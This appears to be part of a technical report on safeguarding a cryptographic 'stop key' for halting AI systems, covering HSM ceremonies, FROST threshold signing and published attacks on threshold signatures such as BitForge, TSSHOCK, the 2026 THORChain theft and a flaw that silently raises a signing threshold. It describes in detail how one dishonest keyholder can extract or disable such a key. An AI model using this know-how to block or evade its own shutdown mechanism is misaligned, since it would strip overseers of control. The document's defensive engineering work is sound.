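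Smartcards have had serious flaws too. *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (Goodin, 2017) describes one called ROCA, which affected cards that banks and large companies had used for more than a decade. The chips generated RSA keys with a hidden regularity that let an attacker compute the private key from the public key without touching the card. Corrected software could not repair a weak key already in use, so owners had to replace the key or the card.

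If a card only helps to unlock an HSM, a thief with a cloned card still needs two more cards and access to the device, although a flaw in one card probably affects all seven if they came from the same maker. A fault like ROCA in the HSM that generated the stop key would be far more dangerous. Every verifier contains the public key, so anyone who took a verifier apart could compute the private key from it, even if the HSM were locked in a safe and guarded.

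Other attacks on smartcards measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. The attacker needs physical possession of the card and some laboratory equipment, so a card in a keyholder's wallet is more vulnerable than one in a sealed bag inside a safe.

### Signing data that nobody has seen

The HSM signs whatever the laptop sends it, so the wrong order can receive a valid signature even when nothing is wrong with the HSM and every keyholder is in the room.

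IANA has a Verisign representative read the request's fingerprint, or hash, aloud to protect the file on its way from Verisign. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash, so an altered file would not match the one read out. However, a tampered laptop could display the right hash and send the HSM something else.

IANA addresses this by setting the laptop's software in advance. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) states that the disc that starts the laptop contains a complete operating system with the signing programs, and that IANA publishes the source code. For the delayed ceremony of 2020, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) offers the disc image for download, along with its fingerprint and the logs of the laptop and the HSM. Outsiders can inspect the image for hidden functions, and participants can check that their disc matches it.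 Participants need a different computer for that check, because a doctored disc could make the laptop display the expected fingerprint.

The signing program also rejects requests for signatures that would be valid in the past or too far in the future, compares the request with the output of the previous ceremony, and requires proof that Verisign has the private half of every key on the list. For a stop key, similar software could reject an order with a reused serial number or an expiry date months away.

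Participants still have to trust the laptop's hardware and the software library that the HSM's maker supplies. A matching fingerprint also does not prove that the original file was correct. If an intruder had altered the file on Verisign's systems, the representative would read out the altered file's fingerprint, and it would still match.

Published logs are also less useful for a stop order, because machines might act on it within seconds. IANA signs weeks before its signatures take effect, which leaves time to find a mistake. A company could add a pause between signing and sending, in which the keyholders check the signed order on a second computer. The check would catch a substituted order, but a tampered laptop might also have the HSM sign an extra order and store it for later. The keyholders would have to check the HSM's log for a second signature and keep the laptop offline and sealed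 afterwards.

### One device enforces the quorum

A larger quorum would do little against most of these attacks, because the quorum works only if the HSM enforces it correctly. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the HSM's firmware can bypass the quorum whether it has three keyholders or seven. With threshold signing, an attacker would have to break into M separate devices, although that method has its own flaws.

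An attacker usually has to get close to a hardware-held key. IANA keeps its HSMs in a safe nearly all the time and connects them to one offline laptop during a ceremony. To use an attack like Ledger's on them, someone would have to tamper with that laptop or its disc, or reach the HSM itself. DigiNotar gave up this protection when it put its HSM on a network that an intruder could reach from the internet.

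Tamper response, duplicate sites and inspection each reduce the remaining risk of holding a key in hardware, but less for a stop key than for the root key.

An HSM with tamper response erases its key when someone attacks the case. According to ICANN, level 4 devices under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard do this even when switched off, but they need constant power, and a long-life battery can become a single point of failure. IANA gave up this feature by choosing the Luna, because IANA would respond to a break-in the same way whichever level of device it used. Erasing a stop key prevents its theft but could block a stop, and an attacker might trigger the erasure for that purpose. Tamper response also doesn't protect against an attack that uses the HSM's ordinary commands.

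A second site keeps the key available when the first fails, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the whole key. If both sites use the same model of HSM, any flaw in that model affects both.

IANA's design relies mainly on inspection. Davies explains that the design mainly guards against undetected entry, because IANA can replace the key once it detects an intrusion. He also warns that adding sites would leave each one idle for longer, giving intruders more time and letting equipment decay unnoticed. IANA's quarterly ceremonies also serve as inspections, but the owner of a stop key would have to schedule inspections separately. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone opened a bag, but they may not notice altered firmware, because the HSM may still look and behave normally.

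If inspection fails, the first use of a stolen stop key would still reveal the theft, because machines would halt unexpectedly. A company with a second public key already in its verifiers could then retire the first, limiting the thief to one false stop, though at a time the thief chose. Petrie's licences lack this safeguard because a forged licence keeps chips running, which looks the same as normal operation. A key theft could therefore go unnoticed until someone tried to stop the chips.

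## Signing jointly without assembling the key

With threshold signing, an attacker cannot take the whole key from a single HSM. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, is probably the most suitable scheme for a new stop key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) gives the full specification. One version of FROST produces Ed25519 signatures, a common format, so verifiers need no special software.

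### Creating a key that nobody has held

In distributed key generation, every keyholder acts as a dealer in Shamir's scheme, handing out points on a line of their own, and the key is the sum of all the secrets. Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic-FROST*, set out the version that FROST uses:

1. Each keyholder picks a random polynomial of degree M−1 and publishes a commitment to each coefficient. They also publish a proof that they know the constant term.
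2. Each keyholder privately sends every other keyholder one point on the polynomial.
3. The recipients check each point against the sender's commitments, and stop if it does not match.
4. Each keyholder adds up the points received, including their own. The total is their share, and they delete the individual points.
5. Anyone can add up the commitments to the constant terms to get the public key.

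A commitment is the coefficient multiplied by G, a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. It hides the coefficient just as a public key hides a private key. Adding commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their coefficients, so a keyholder can use them to check a point on the polynomial without learning the coefficients.

The 2-of-3 example from Shamir's scheme had the line 5 + 3x modulo 11 and the shares 8, 0 and 3. Three keyholders could have created the same shares without a dealer:

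| Sender | Secret line | Point for keyholder 1 | Point for keyholder 2 | Point for keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 | 1 + 4x | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Keyholder 2 | 7 + 2x | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Keyholder 3 | 8 + 8x | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody computes the bottom line's formula. Each keyholder sees only their own line and their own column.

The proof in step 1 guards against a cheat who waits for the others' commitments and builds their own from them so that they know the private half of the resulting public key. The keyholders also have to agree on whether the procedure succeeded. If one device reports success while the others report an error and delete their shares, the company could load a public key into its verifiers that nobody can sign for. Test signatures would reveal this in time. With a 3-of-7 quorum, three test signatures by different trios are enough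 to try all seven devices.

A company could also use the simpler method that Connolly and colleagues describe, in which a dealer splits the key into shares and must then delete it. The keyholders can check that their shares are consistent, but they have to trust that the dealer deleted the key.

### Storing the shares

Each device stores its keyholder's number and share, the group's public key Y, and a public key for every individual share. Only the share is secret. If the keyholders of a 3-of-7 group permanently lose five shares, they lose the key.

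Backups make that less likely, but each is another copy to steal. In *Distributed Key Generation for FROST*, Ruffing and Nick propose ChillDKG, a draft protocol that keeps the backup small. According to Bitcoin Magazine, a keyholder can restore a share from the device's seed (the secret it started with) and public data that is the same for everyone. A keyholder who loses the public data can get it from an honest colleague, so each keyholder needs to protect only a copy of the seed, perhaps on paper in a safe.

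### From an order to a signature

FROST divides an ordinary Schnorr signature among several signers. To make one alone, a signer with private key s and public key Y = s·G picks a random nonce r and computes R = r·G. A hash function H turns R, Y and the order m into a number called the challenge, c = H(R, Y, m). The signer then computes

z = r + c·s

and publishes R and z as the signature. The verifier recomputes c and checks that z·G = R + c·Y. The nonce hides the key, since many combinations of r and s would give the same z.

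The formula for z adds secrets together and multiplies them only by a public number, so signers can compute it in parts and add up the results. A coordinator, which can be a server or one of the keyholders' devices, passes the messages:

1. The coordinator chooses at least M keyholders.
2. The device of each keyholder i picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢ·G and Eᵢ = eᵢ·G.
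3. The coordinator sends everyone the order m and the list B of all the commitments.
4. Each keyholder reads the order and approves or refuses it. The device checks that its own commitments are in the list.
5. Each device computes a binding factor for every signer, ρᵢ = H₁(Y, m, B, i). It adds up Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all the signers to get R, and computes c = H(R, Y, m).
6. Each device returns zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc and deletes its nonces. Here sᵢ is the keyholder's share and λᵢ is the multiplier from Shamir's scheme.
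7. The coordinator adds the answers to get z, checks the signature and publishes it.

The terms λᵢsᵢ add up to the key s, and the terms dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ add up to a joint nonce r. The total is therefore r + c·s, as in the ordinary formula, so the verifier cannot tell a joint signature from one made by a single signer.

In the example modulo 11, keyholders 1 and 2 have the shares 8 and 0, with multipliers 2 and −1. Let r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 6 be their combined nonces dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ, and let the challenge be 3.

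- Keyholder 1 returns 4 + 2·8·3 = 52, which is 8 modulo 11.
- Keyholder 2 returns 6 − 0·3 = 6.
- The coordinator adds 8 + 6 = 14, which is 3.

Someone with the whole key would have used the nonce 4 + 6 = 10 and computed 10 + 3·5 = 25, which also reduces to 3. The two keyholders got the same result although nobody computed the key, 5.

The coordinator never sees a share. According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and M−1 keyholders still cannot forge a signature. The messages can travel over a public channel, as long as the devices can tell who sent them. If the coordinator shows different orders to different keyholders, their devices compute different challenges and the answers do not add up to a valid signature.

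Joint signing still depends on step 4. Connolly and colleagues recommend that devices check the content of a message before signing it. Order templates would help here, as they do at a ceremony, because a device could reject any message that does not fit one.

### What the binding factor prevents

Suppose each keyholder used a single nonce and no binding factor. A dishonest keyholder could start many signing sessions at once, all for harmless test orders, and wait for the honest keyholders' commitments in each before choosing their own. Each choice would change that session's challenge. With enough sessions, the dishonest keyholder could find choices that make the challenges add up to the challenge for another order, such as one that halts every model. The sum of the honest keyholders' answers would then be their part of a signature on an order they had never seen.

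The binding factor ρᵢ ties each answer to one order and one list of commitments. If the attacker changes a commitment, every honest keyholder's ρᵢ changes, and so does the combined nonce the attacker was targeting. The attacker can therefore no longer adjust the challenges while the honest contributions stay fixed.

### Why a nonce works only once

If keyholder 1 used the combined nonce 4 again with a challenge of 5 instead of 3, the second answer would be 4 + 2·8·5 = 84, or 7 modulo 11. An attacker who saw both answers could subtract the first from the second to cancel the nonce. The answers differ by 7 − 8 = −1, or 10 modulo 11, and the challenges differ by 2, so twice the share is 10 / 2 = 5. The share is 8, because 2·8 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

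In full FROST, the binding factor changes the combined nonce each time, so the attacker has three unknowns (dᵢ, eᵢ and the share) and needs three answers made with the same pair of nonces. This gives little protection against reuse, and the specification forbids using a pair even twice.

Nonces can be reused even without a programming error. Suppose a keyholder's laptop completes step 2 and an automatic backup copies its memory. The laptop signs and deletes its nonces, then breaks down, and an administrator restores the backup. This restores the nonces too, with no record that they were used. A dishonest coordinator could then send a new list of commitments and collect another answer. Backups should therefore include the share but never the nonces, and a restored device should start every session afresh.

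Ordinary Ed25519 software avoids repeating nonces by computing each one from the key and the message. *Dangers Of Determinism In Threshold Signatures* shows that this is unsafe when several people sign. A dishonest signer can request two signatures on the same message and use a different nonce of their own each time. The other signer's software computes the same nonce both times while the challenge changes, so the dishonest signer can work out the other's secret share. FROST devices instead generate 32 fresh random bytes for each nonce and hash them together with the share, in case the random number generator is poor.

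Keyholders can complete step 2 in advance, since it does not involve the order. Cimatti and colleagues describe devices that prepare nonces in batches, so that signing takes only one exchange. This would save time in an emergency, but anyone who copied a stored pair of nonces could compute the keyholder's share from the next answer. The devices would have to guard the nonces as carefully as the share, perhaps for years. A company with time for a second exchange would do better to pick the nonces on the day of signing.

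A faulty calculation can also leak information about a share. *BIP445* (siv2r, 2026), a draft specification of FROST for Bitcoin, recommends that each device check its own answer before sending it.

### When a keyholder drops out or sends rubbish

FROST needs an answer from everyone on the commitment list, because R includes all their nonces. If keyholder 2 disconnects after step 3, keyholder 3 cannot take their place, because R would be different and keyholder 1's multiplier would be 7 instead of 2. The coordinator has to start again with a new list, and keyholder 1 has to pick new nonces.

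If keyholder 2 sends 9 instead of 6, the total is 6 instead of 3 and the signature fails. The coordinator can then test each answer separately by checking that

zᵢ·G = Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ + c·λᵢ·Yᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the public key for that keyholder's share. Cryptographers call this identifiable abort: the attempt fails, but the coordinator learns whose answer was wrong and can leave that person out of the next one. It works only if the coordinator can be sure who sent each message.

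Keyholders can also send everything directly to each other instead of using a coordinator, but they can then identify cheaters less reliably. CertiK's *Threshold Cryptography II* describes how a dishonest participant can send different commitments to different people, making honest participants' answers appear wrong. With a stop key, the group could then exclude people it needs for a quorum.

A keyholder who doesn't respond is harder to deal with than one who sends a wrong answer, because the coordinator cannot tell sabotage from a slow connection. Running a separate session for every possible trio of seven keyholders would take 35 sessions. *ROAST* describes a better method. The coordinator keeps a list of keyholders who are ready. Whenever the list has M names on it, the coordinator removes them and starts a session with those keyholders. Anyone who returns a valid answer goes back on the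 list.

A saboteur who never answers stays off the list, so each one can hold up only one session. In a 3-of-7 group, four saboteurs can spoil at most four sessions, so the fifth at the latest will consist of three honest keyholders. In *ROAST* (2022), Ruffing and colleagues tested a 67-of-100 group with 33 saboteurs, and the honest signers still finished within seconds. The paper sets three conditions for the underlying scheme: one preparatory round and one signing round, identifiable abort, and security when several sessions run at once. FROST meets all three, the last because of its binding factor.

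Ruffing and colleagues had automated signers in mind, such as the 15 servers that jointly control the funds of Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. Human keyholders would be too slow to approve every session, so they should approve an order once and have their software answer every session for that exact order, with new nonces each time. The coordinator can still block a signature by doing nothing, so a company should have several coordinators and let any keyholder's device take over the role.

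### Threshold ECDSA and BLS

A company that designs its own verifiers can choose Schnorr signatures. One that relies on existing chips may find that they accept only ECDSA, another common scheme. The keyholders can create an ECDSA key in the same way, as Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, in *threshold ecdsa learnings*, point out, but signing is much harder. With a private key s, a nonce k, the order's hash h and a public number q derived from the nonce, the signer computes

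(h + q·s) / k.

The keyholders have to share both s and k, since anyone who learned k could work out s. They cannot divide by a shared number piece by piece. zkSecurity's *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks* explains one way round this, which is to replace the nonce with its inverse. The formula becomes h·k + q·k·s, but this still includes the product of two shared secrets. With two signers, that product is

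(k₁ + k₂)(s₁ + s₂) = k₁s₁ + k₁s₂ + k₂s₁ + k₂s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are their shares after multiplication by λ. Keyholder 1 can compute k₁s₁ alone, but k₁s₂ needs a secret from each of them.

One solution uses Paillier encryption, which lets people add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. Suppose k₁ is 3 and s₂ is 4. Keyholder 1 encrypts the 3 and sends it to Keyholder 2, who multiplies the encrypted number by 4, subtracts a random number, say 5, and sends the result back. Keyholder 1 decrypts it and gets 7. The 7 and the 5 add up to the product, 12, but neither keyholder has learned the other's secret. They can then add these pieces to the rest of their answers, much as in FROST.

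Another solution is oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. Two keyholders can multiply their secrets by repeating this for each binary digit. *Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. Jiang, Tang and Xue (2026), in *Three-Round (Robust) Threshold ECDSA from Threshold CL Encryption*, still count three rounds as the state of the art, but note that each signer in the 2023 protocol has to send more data as the group grows. They propose another three-round scheme to avoid this.

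Three signers have six mixed products to convert. The devices must also check that every signer used the right numbers, because a dishonest signer could otherwise learn about the others' secrets. This takes far more code than FROST, which leaves more room for mistakes.

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, need no nonces and only one message from each signer. The signature is the private key multiplied by a curve point computed from the order. Each keyholder multiplies that point by their share and sends the result, and anyone can combine M results using Shamir's multipliers. If the number 4 stands in for the point, keyholder 1, whose share is 8, sends 8·4 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11, and keyholder 2, whose share is 0, sends 0. Combining them gives 2·10 − 0 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The whole key, 5, gives the same result, since 5·4 is also 20.

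Because the multipliers are applied only at the end, the keyholders do not need to know who else will sign. They can answer hours apart, the coordinator can use the first M valid answers, and a restored backup cannot cause nonce reuse. BLS therefore suits an emergency in which nobody knows who will be reachable.

However, the verifier must compute pairings, a more complex kind of elliptic-curve calculation that an existing chip may not support. Cimatti and colleagues also report that the most widely used version of threshold BLS tolerates M−1 dishonest keyholders only if M−1 is less than half of N. A 4-of-7 quorum meets that condition, but a 5-of-7 quorum does not.

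| Scheme | Rounds of messages | Secret nonces | If a chosen keyholder drops out | What the verifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 2 | Two per keyholder | Start again with new nonces | An ordinary Schnorr check, such as Ed25519 |
| Threshold ECDSA | 3 in the best designs | One, shared among the signers | Start again, except in robust designs | An ordinary ECDSA check |
| Threshold BLS | 1 | None | Use another keyholder's answer | A pairing-based check |

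### Refreshing shares and replacing keyholders

An attacker might steal one share this year and another two years later. The keyholders can make the first stolen share useless by changing all the shares without changing the key. They add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, which moves every point on the line except the one at zero.

If the keyholders add 4x to the line 5 + 3x, their shares change from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4, working modulo 11. Each keyholder contributes a random part of the added slope, so nobody chooses it alone. The new shares of keyholders 1 and 2 still correspond to the key, 5, since 2·1 − 8 = −6, which equals 5 modulo 11. A thief with keyholder 1's old share and keyholder 2's new one would compute 2·8 − 8 = 8 instead of 5.

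A stop key may stay in service for years, so its shares are worth refreshing regularly. The company could do this on the same day as the test orders, which would then also show whether the new shares work. A keyholder who misses a refresh has an old share that does not combine with the new ones, so the company needs to know how many keyholders have completed the refresh before anyone deletes an old share.

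Keyholders can use similar methods to restore a lost share or create one for a new colleague. M of them jointly compute another point on the polynomial, masking their contributions so that the recipient learns only the resulting share. To lower M by one, the group can reveal one extra share to every keyholder. Removing a keyholder or raising M requires a new set of shares.

Cimatti and colleagues combined FROST with a protocol called CHURP to handle all these changes without a dealer or a new public key. In one of their uses, which resembles a stop key, a group that approves blocks in a blockchain changes its members, but everyone else's software recognises only one public key. Their scheme again requires M−1 to be less than half of N, and it assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so the keyholders have to be online together.

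Refreshing the shares does not cancel the old ones. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who replace Eve with Carol in a 2-of-3 group. Eve's old share becomes useless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs, but if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign. In the numerical example, the old shares of keyholders 2 and 3 would still combine to give the key, 5.

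Old backups cause the same problem even when everyone is honest. A seed that can recreate the original share will still do so after a refresh, so keyholders have to destroy their old backups as well as the share on the device. A company can collect a smartcard from someone who leaves, but it cannot verify that every copy of an old share has been destroyed. If it suspects that M old shares survive, it needs a new key and has to update every verifier. Blockchain Commons also advises treating these features as experimental until they have had a full security review, although some libraries and apps already include them.

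### What the keyholders' devices still decide

Threshold signing protects the key, but each keyholder still relies on a screen to show what they are signing. As with the laptop at a ceremony, malware could display one order while the device signs another, though the attacker would have to do this on M devices instead of one.

An attacker who captures M devices can sign without the keyholders. If the shares are readable, the attacker can also combine them into the whole key and keep signing after the company has recovered the devices. Keeping each share inside its own small HSM would make it harder to copy, but malware on the attached computer could still send the HSM false orders to sign.

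The devices should also differ, since a single flaw could otherwise expose them all. Connolly and colleagues include test data with known results so developers can check that their programs follow the specification. A company could therefore give its keyholders FROST software from two or three different developers, on different kinds of device, and choose M so that the keyholders using any one product cannot form a quorum.

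## Known flaws in threshold signature protocols

A threshold signature should keep the key safe as long as fewer than M keyholders are dishonest. The worst published flaws let one dishonest participant recover the whole key or make it unusable. Developers have since fixed or withdrawn the affected designs, but not every user installed the fixes in time.

Most of the flaws that let an attacker steal a key are in threshold ECDSA, and many come from GG18 and GG20, two protocols that Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published in 2018 and 2020. Binance, ING Bank and the cryptocurrency wallet maker ZenGo released free software based on them, and other companies copied it.

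### An encryption key that nobody checked

Both protocols use Paillier encryption to multiply two secrets. The keyholder who receives an encrypted number uses a random number, called the mask, to hide their own secret in the reply. Each keyholder creates a Paillier key pair when the group creates the signing key. The public key is a very large number that should be the product of exactly two large primes known only to the key's owner.

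A dishonest keyholder can instead multiply together many small primes and one huge prime that brings the product to the required length. Nobody else can tell, because there is no quick way to count the prime factors of such a large number. The dishonest keyholder can then choose inputs for which the replies reveal the remainder when the other keyholder's secret share is divided by one of the small primes. Several such remainders together can identify the share. For example, if a number below 105 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, it must be 23. Identifying a real share takes about sixteen somewhat larger primes.

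The proof that the software required for each Paillier key ruled out only repeated factors. The remedy is a stronger proof, in which each keyholder shows that their number has exactly two suitable prime factors. This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that it doesn't reveal the factors themselves. The other keyholders refuse to continue without it.

### BitForge and the number of signatures an attacker needs

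*Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) describes four attacks that recover the whole key through one corrupted participant. Depending on the target, an attacker needs about a million signatures, 256, 16 or one. All three authors work at Fireblocks, a digital-asset wallet provider. The attacks became known as BitForge after Fireblocks disclosed most of them in August 2023.

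The number of signatures the attacker needs depends on the length of the mask in GG18 and GG20. In the original versions the mask is long enough to hide the reply completely, so the attacker has to guess a remainder and see whether the signature comes out valid. This takes about a million signatures for each of the other participants. In 2021 Gennaro and Goldfeder shortened the mask to close a minor leak that other researchers had found. With the shorter mask, the attacker can read a remainder directly from each reply, and 16 signatures are enough however many participants there are. All 16 can be valid, so nothing looks wrong. Most developers had never adopted the 2021 change, so they were not exposed to the faster attack.

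The attack that takes 256 signatures works on Lindell17, a protocol for two participants. The corrupted participant sends a message that produces a valid signature only if a particular binary digit of the other's share is 0, so each success or failure reveals one digit. Lindell's paper specifies that participants should stop signing after an invalid signature, but every implementation that Makriyannis and colleagues found was vulnerable. Following that rule is also risky, because anyone who could alter one message in transit could lock the key indefinitely and, if it were a stop key, block the stop. Makriyannis and colleagues recommend adding a proof that each message is well formed, which prevents the leak without the risk of locking the key.

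BitGo, a company that holds digital assets for clients, wrote its own protocol, which resembled GG18 without any of the zero-knowledge proofs. An attacker could recover the key from this protocol in the first round of the first signing session.

Makriyannis and colleagues tested two of the attacks on live services, using wallets they had opened themselves. They recovered ZenGo's key share after 256 signatures and BitGo's after one. More than ten companies and free software libraries had the GG18 and GG20 flaw, and five had the Lindell17 flaw.

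### TSSHOCK and forged proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs help only if a dishonest participant cannot forge them. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could forge one such proof in nine implementations. The attacks, known as TSSHOCK, involve another set of numbers that each participant publishes when the group creates or reshares a key. The other participants later use these numbers to hide their own secrets, so badly chosen numbers expose those secrets.

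The publisher has to prove that the numbers are sound by answering a series of challenges, each of which a cheat has an even chance of getting past. With 80 challenges, the chance of passing them all is one in 2⁸⁰. The program computes the challenges by hashing the contents of the proof, so that nobody has to wait for a live questioner. This also means that a cheat can make any number of attempts in private. Nguyen and colleagues found three mistakes:

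- Some programs joined the numbers with a separator before hashing them, although the separator could also occur inside a number. Different lists could then have the same hash, and a cheat could see the challenges before settling on a list.
- Some replaced the series with a single challenge chosen from a much larger range, which is no substitute for repetition.
- One used so few challenges that a cheat could simply guess them.

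One dishonest participant could carry out an attack on eight of the nine implementations, and no attack needed more than two signing sessions. The affected libraries included those of Binance and THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies.

Kudelski Security's *Multiple CVEs in threshold cryptography implementations* reports the separator mistake in another company's library. With a dollar sign as the separator, the pair "a$" and "b" has the same hash as the pair "a" and "$b". The auditors also found that an eavesdropper could record some proofs and reuse them in a later session, and that the running time of some calculations could leak secrets.

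A program can correct the hashing by including the length of each number, but everyone in the group has to switch because old and new programs would compute different challenges. A company updating seven keyholders' devices one at a time would always have at least four on the same version, which is enough for a 3-of-7 quorum. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the group could not sign a stop order during the part of the update when neither version had five devices.

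### The THORChain theft of May 2026

THORChain keeps its customers' money in vaults. Independent operators called validators jointly hold each vault's key, and about two-thirds of them, such as 12 out of 18, must take part in a signature. They used the GG20 protocol for most currencies. On 15 May 2026 a thief emptied one of the vaults, taking about $10.7 million according to zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*.

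The thief gained access by joining the THORChain network as a validator operator. Rekt's *THORChain* describes a new account that appeared in the developers' chat on 1 May and asked how to get a validator admitted quickly. On 13 May a new operator joined with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE, THORChain's currency. The network randomly assigned the operator's machine to one of five vaults.

In its second report on the theft, THORChain blames a combination of three minor flaws in its signing library. A third report by THORChain explains them in more detail:

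- The library did not check that a Paillier key had only two prime factors. It checked the length, looked for factors below 1,000 and required a proof that no factor was repeated. The thief's key was the product of 17 small primes and one huge one, and it passed all three tests.
- Participants had to prove that the number they encrypted was within a permitted range. The library accepted proofs that were not tied to the encrypted number, so the thief could send a number far above the limit.
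- When honest validators proved that they had used a proper mask, their proofs gave part of the mask away.

THORChain's validators leaked the mask because the random numbers they added to hide it were too small. A validator multiplies the mask by a public challenge and adds a random number to the product. If the mask is 46 and the challenge is 100, adding 35,000 gives 39,600, which does not help in finding the mask. Adding only 350 gives 4,950, and dividing that by 100 gives 49.5, which is close to 46.

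THORChain used the original, longer mask, which makes the BitForge attack slow. With the malformed key alone, the thief would have had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything from a session. Once the validators' proofs exposed the mask, the thief learned a remainder from every session.

About 16 sessions with a particular validator were enough to recover its share. The thief made signing fail repeatedly rather than wait for the network to process 16 transactions. According to the third report, the thief's machine completed the round in which the secrets leaked and then spoiled the next one, so the validators retried the same transaction. The second report places the failures in the leaking round itself. Signing failed 864 times in two and a half days, or about once every four minutes. The set of signers varied between attempts, which may be why the thief needed so many.

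Each failure brought the thief a small penalty and looked like the faults any large network has. Counting failures by validator would have shown that one machine was causing far more than its share, but nobody was doing this. Once the thief had the whole key, they emptied the vault with a single validly signed transaction, too fast for THORChain's automatic checks to stop it.

Binance, whose library THORChain had copied, had already fixed two of the three flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain's developers kept the old version because they saw no practical way to exploit any of the flaws on its own, and because changing cryptographic code is laborious and risky. They were also planning to replace GG20. In late 2025 they rechecked BitForge and TSSHOCK and concluded that neither attack worked against their version. Nobody had published the combination that the thief used, and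 THORChain's auditors had not found it.

The attack was hard to reproduce. THORChain's security team had the compromised shares, knew where to look and used the most advanced AI models available, but still needed two cryptographers working around the clock to produce a working demonstration. An outside researcher known as Banteg partially reproduced the attack, according to Blockworks, but cautioned that this did not prove an efficient attack on a live group of validators. The thief evidently had rare skills, but that is little reassurance for a key that must stay safe for years, since later models will probably need less expert help. AI had also made it harder to hear about flaws, because a surge of poor AI-generated reports had led THORChain to suspend its rewards for reporting bugs in March 2026.

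The repaired software requires two new proofs about every Paillier key, one that it has exactly two prime factors and one that neither is too small. Forging the first would take about 38,000 years, even at a trillion attempts a second. The software also rejects proofs that are not tied to the encrypted number, and it hides the mask properly, partly by making it shorter. BitForge needs only 16 signatures when the mask is shorter, so this change is safe only with the new check on Paillier keys. A network that adopted the shorter mask alone could have become easier to attack.

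A company with a stop key would be even more tempted to postpone updates, because the software would run only a few times a year and appear to work. It should install every security fix for its signing library as a complete release, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack, and then make a test signature.

### One keyholder who can disable the key

An attacker who wants to keep an AI system running only needs to disable the stop key, not gain use of it. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* disclosed in 2024 that one participant in distributed key generation could secretly raise the number of signers required.

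In the earlier 2-of-3 example, each keyholder picked a secret line and the three lines added up to 5 + 3x, modulo 11. Suppose keyholder 3 uses the parabola 8 + 8x + x² instead of the line 8 + 8x. Keyholder 3 also publishes a commitment to the extra coefficient, so every point passes the recipients' checks. The total is now 5 + 3x + x², and the shares are 9, 4 and 1. When keyholders 1 and 2 combine theirs, they get 2·9 − 4 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11 instead of 5, so any signature they make will be invalid. All three together can still sign, so the quorum has changed from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3. If keyholder 3 had added an x³ term, signing would take four shares, so even all three keyholders together could not sign.

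To fix this, the devices should check that each keyholder publishes exactly M commitments, one for each coefficient of the polynomial for an M-of-N quorum. If anyone publishes more or fewer, the devices should abandon the procedure.

Auditors at Trail of Bits discovered the problem while reviewing the version of FROST used by Chainflip, another network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Chainflip's version already included the check, and the auditors wondered whether others did too. They found ten implementations without it. Seven of these were based on FROST, including the reference implementation that Chelsea Komlo maintains and the Zcash Foundation's implementation. Trail of Bits told the maintainers in January 2024, and four reported that they had fixed the problem or planned to.

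This flaw matters more for a stop key than for most other keys. The operators of a network that signs all day would notice within minutes that a new key did not work, probably before the key held much money. A company could install a stop key's public key in every data centre and learn of the problem only when three keyholders tried to stop a system. Trail of Bits adds that the software might wrongly identify honest participants as the cause of the failure, and the company could then waste time excluding them.

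A test signature can miss a raised threshold if more keyholders sign than the original threshold requires. If someone raises a 3-of-7 threshold to seven, a test with all seven keyholders would still succeed, because seven shares are enough for the altered polynomial. Any one keyholder could then block a real stop by not taking part. Each test should therefore use exactly three keyholders.

The same sabotage could happen when keyholders refresh their shares. Trail of Bits found no vulnerable refresh software, but warned that the damage would be greater because the key is already in use and could become unrecoverable. The devices should count the commitments at every refresh, and the keyholders should make test signatures with the new shares before they delete the old ones.

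### Errors in the protocol itself

Programmers who follow an academic paper exactly, as Kudelski Security advises, can reproduce flaws in the paper. This happened with CGGMP21, a later threshold ECDSA protocol that several wallet companies use. Varlakov (2025), in *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained*, writes that the protocol's published instructions left out one check in the proof about Paillier keys. The protocol's security proof assumed that participants made this check, so programs that followed the instructions exactly could leak the whole key. The 2024 revision of the paper includes the missing check.

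Varlakov works at Dfns, a wallet company that had to patch its own library. The patches also dealt with a forgery that becomes possible when a company combines two shortcuts, preparing most of a signature before the message is known and sending the signers only the message's hash, which is called raw signing. An attacker who sees the public part of the prepared signature can submit a specially constructed hash, get it signed and convert the result into a signature on a different message. Varlakov says this can't be fixed without effectively creating a different protocol, so the newest version of the library prevents the shortcuts from being combined. Dfns also released a quick patch for users who could not upgrade immediately, but it adds only the missing check.

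A company that used threshold ECDSA for a stop key might well want to prepare signatures in advance to save time in an emergency. It would then have to send the full order to every keyholder's device, which needs it anyway to compare it with an approved template.

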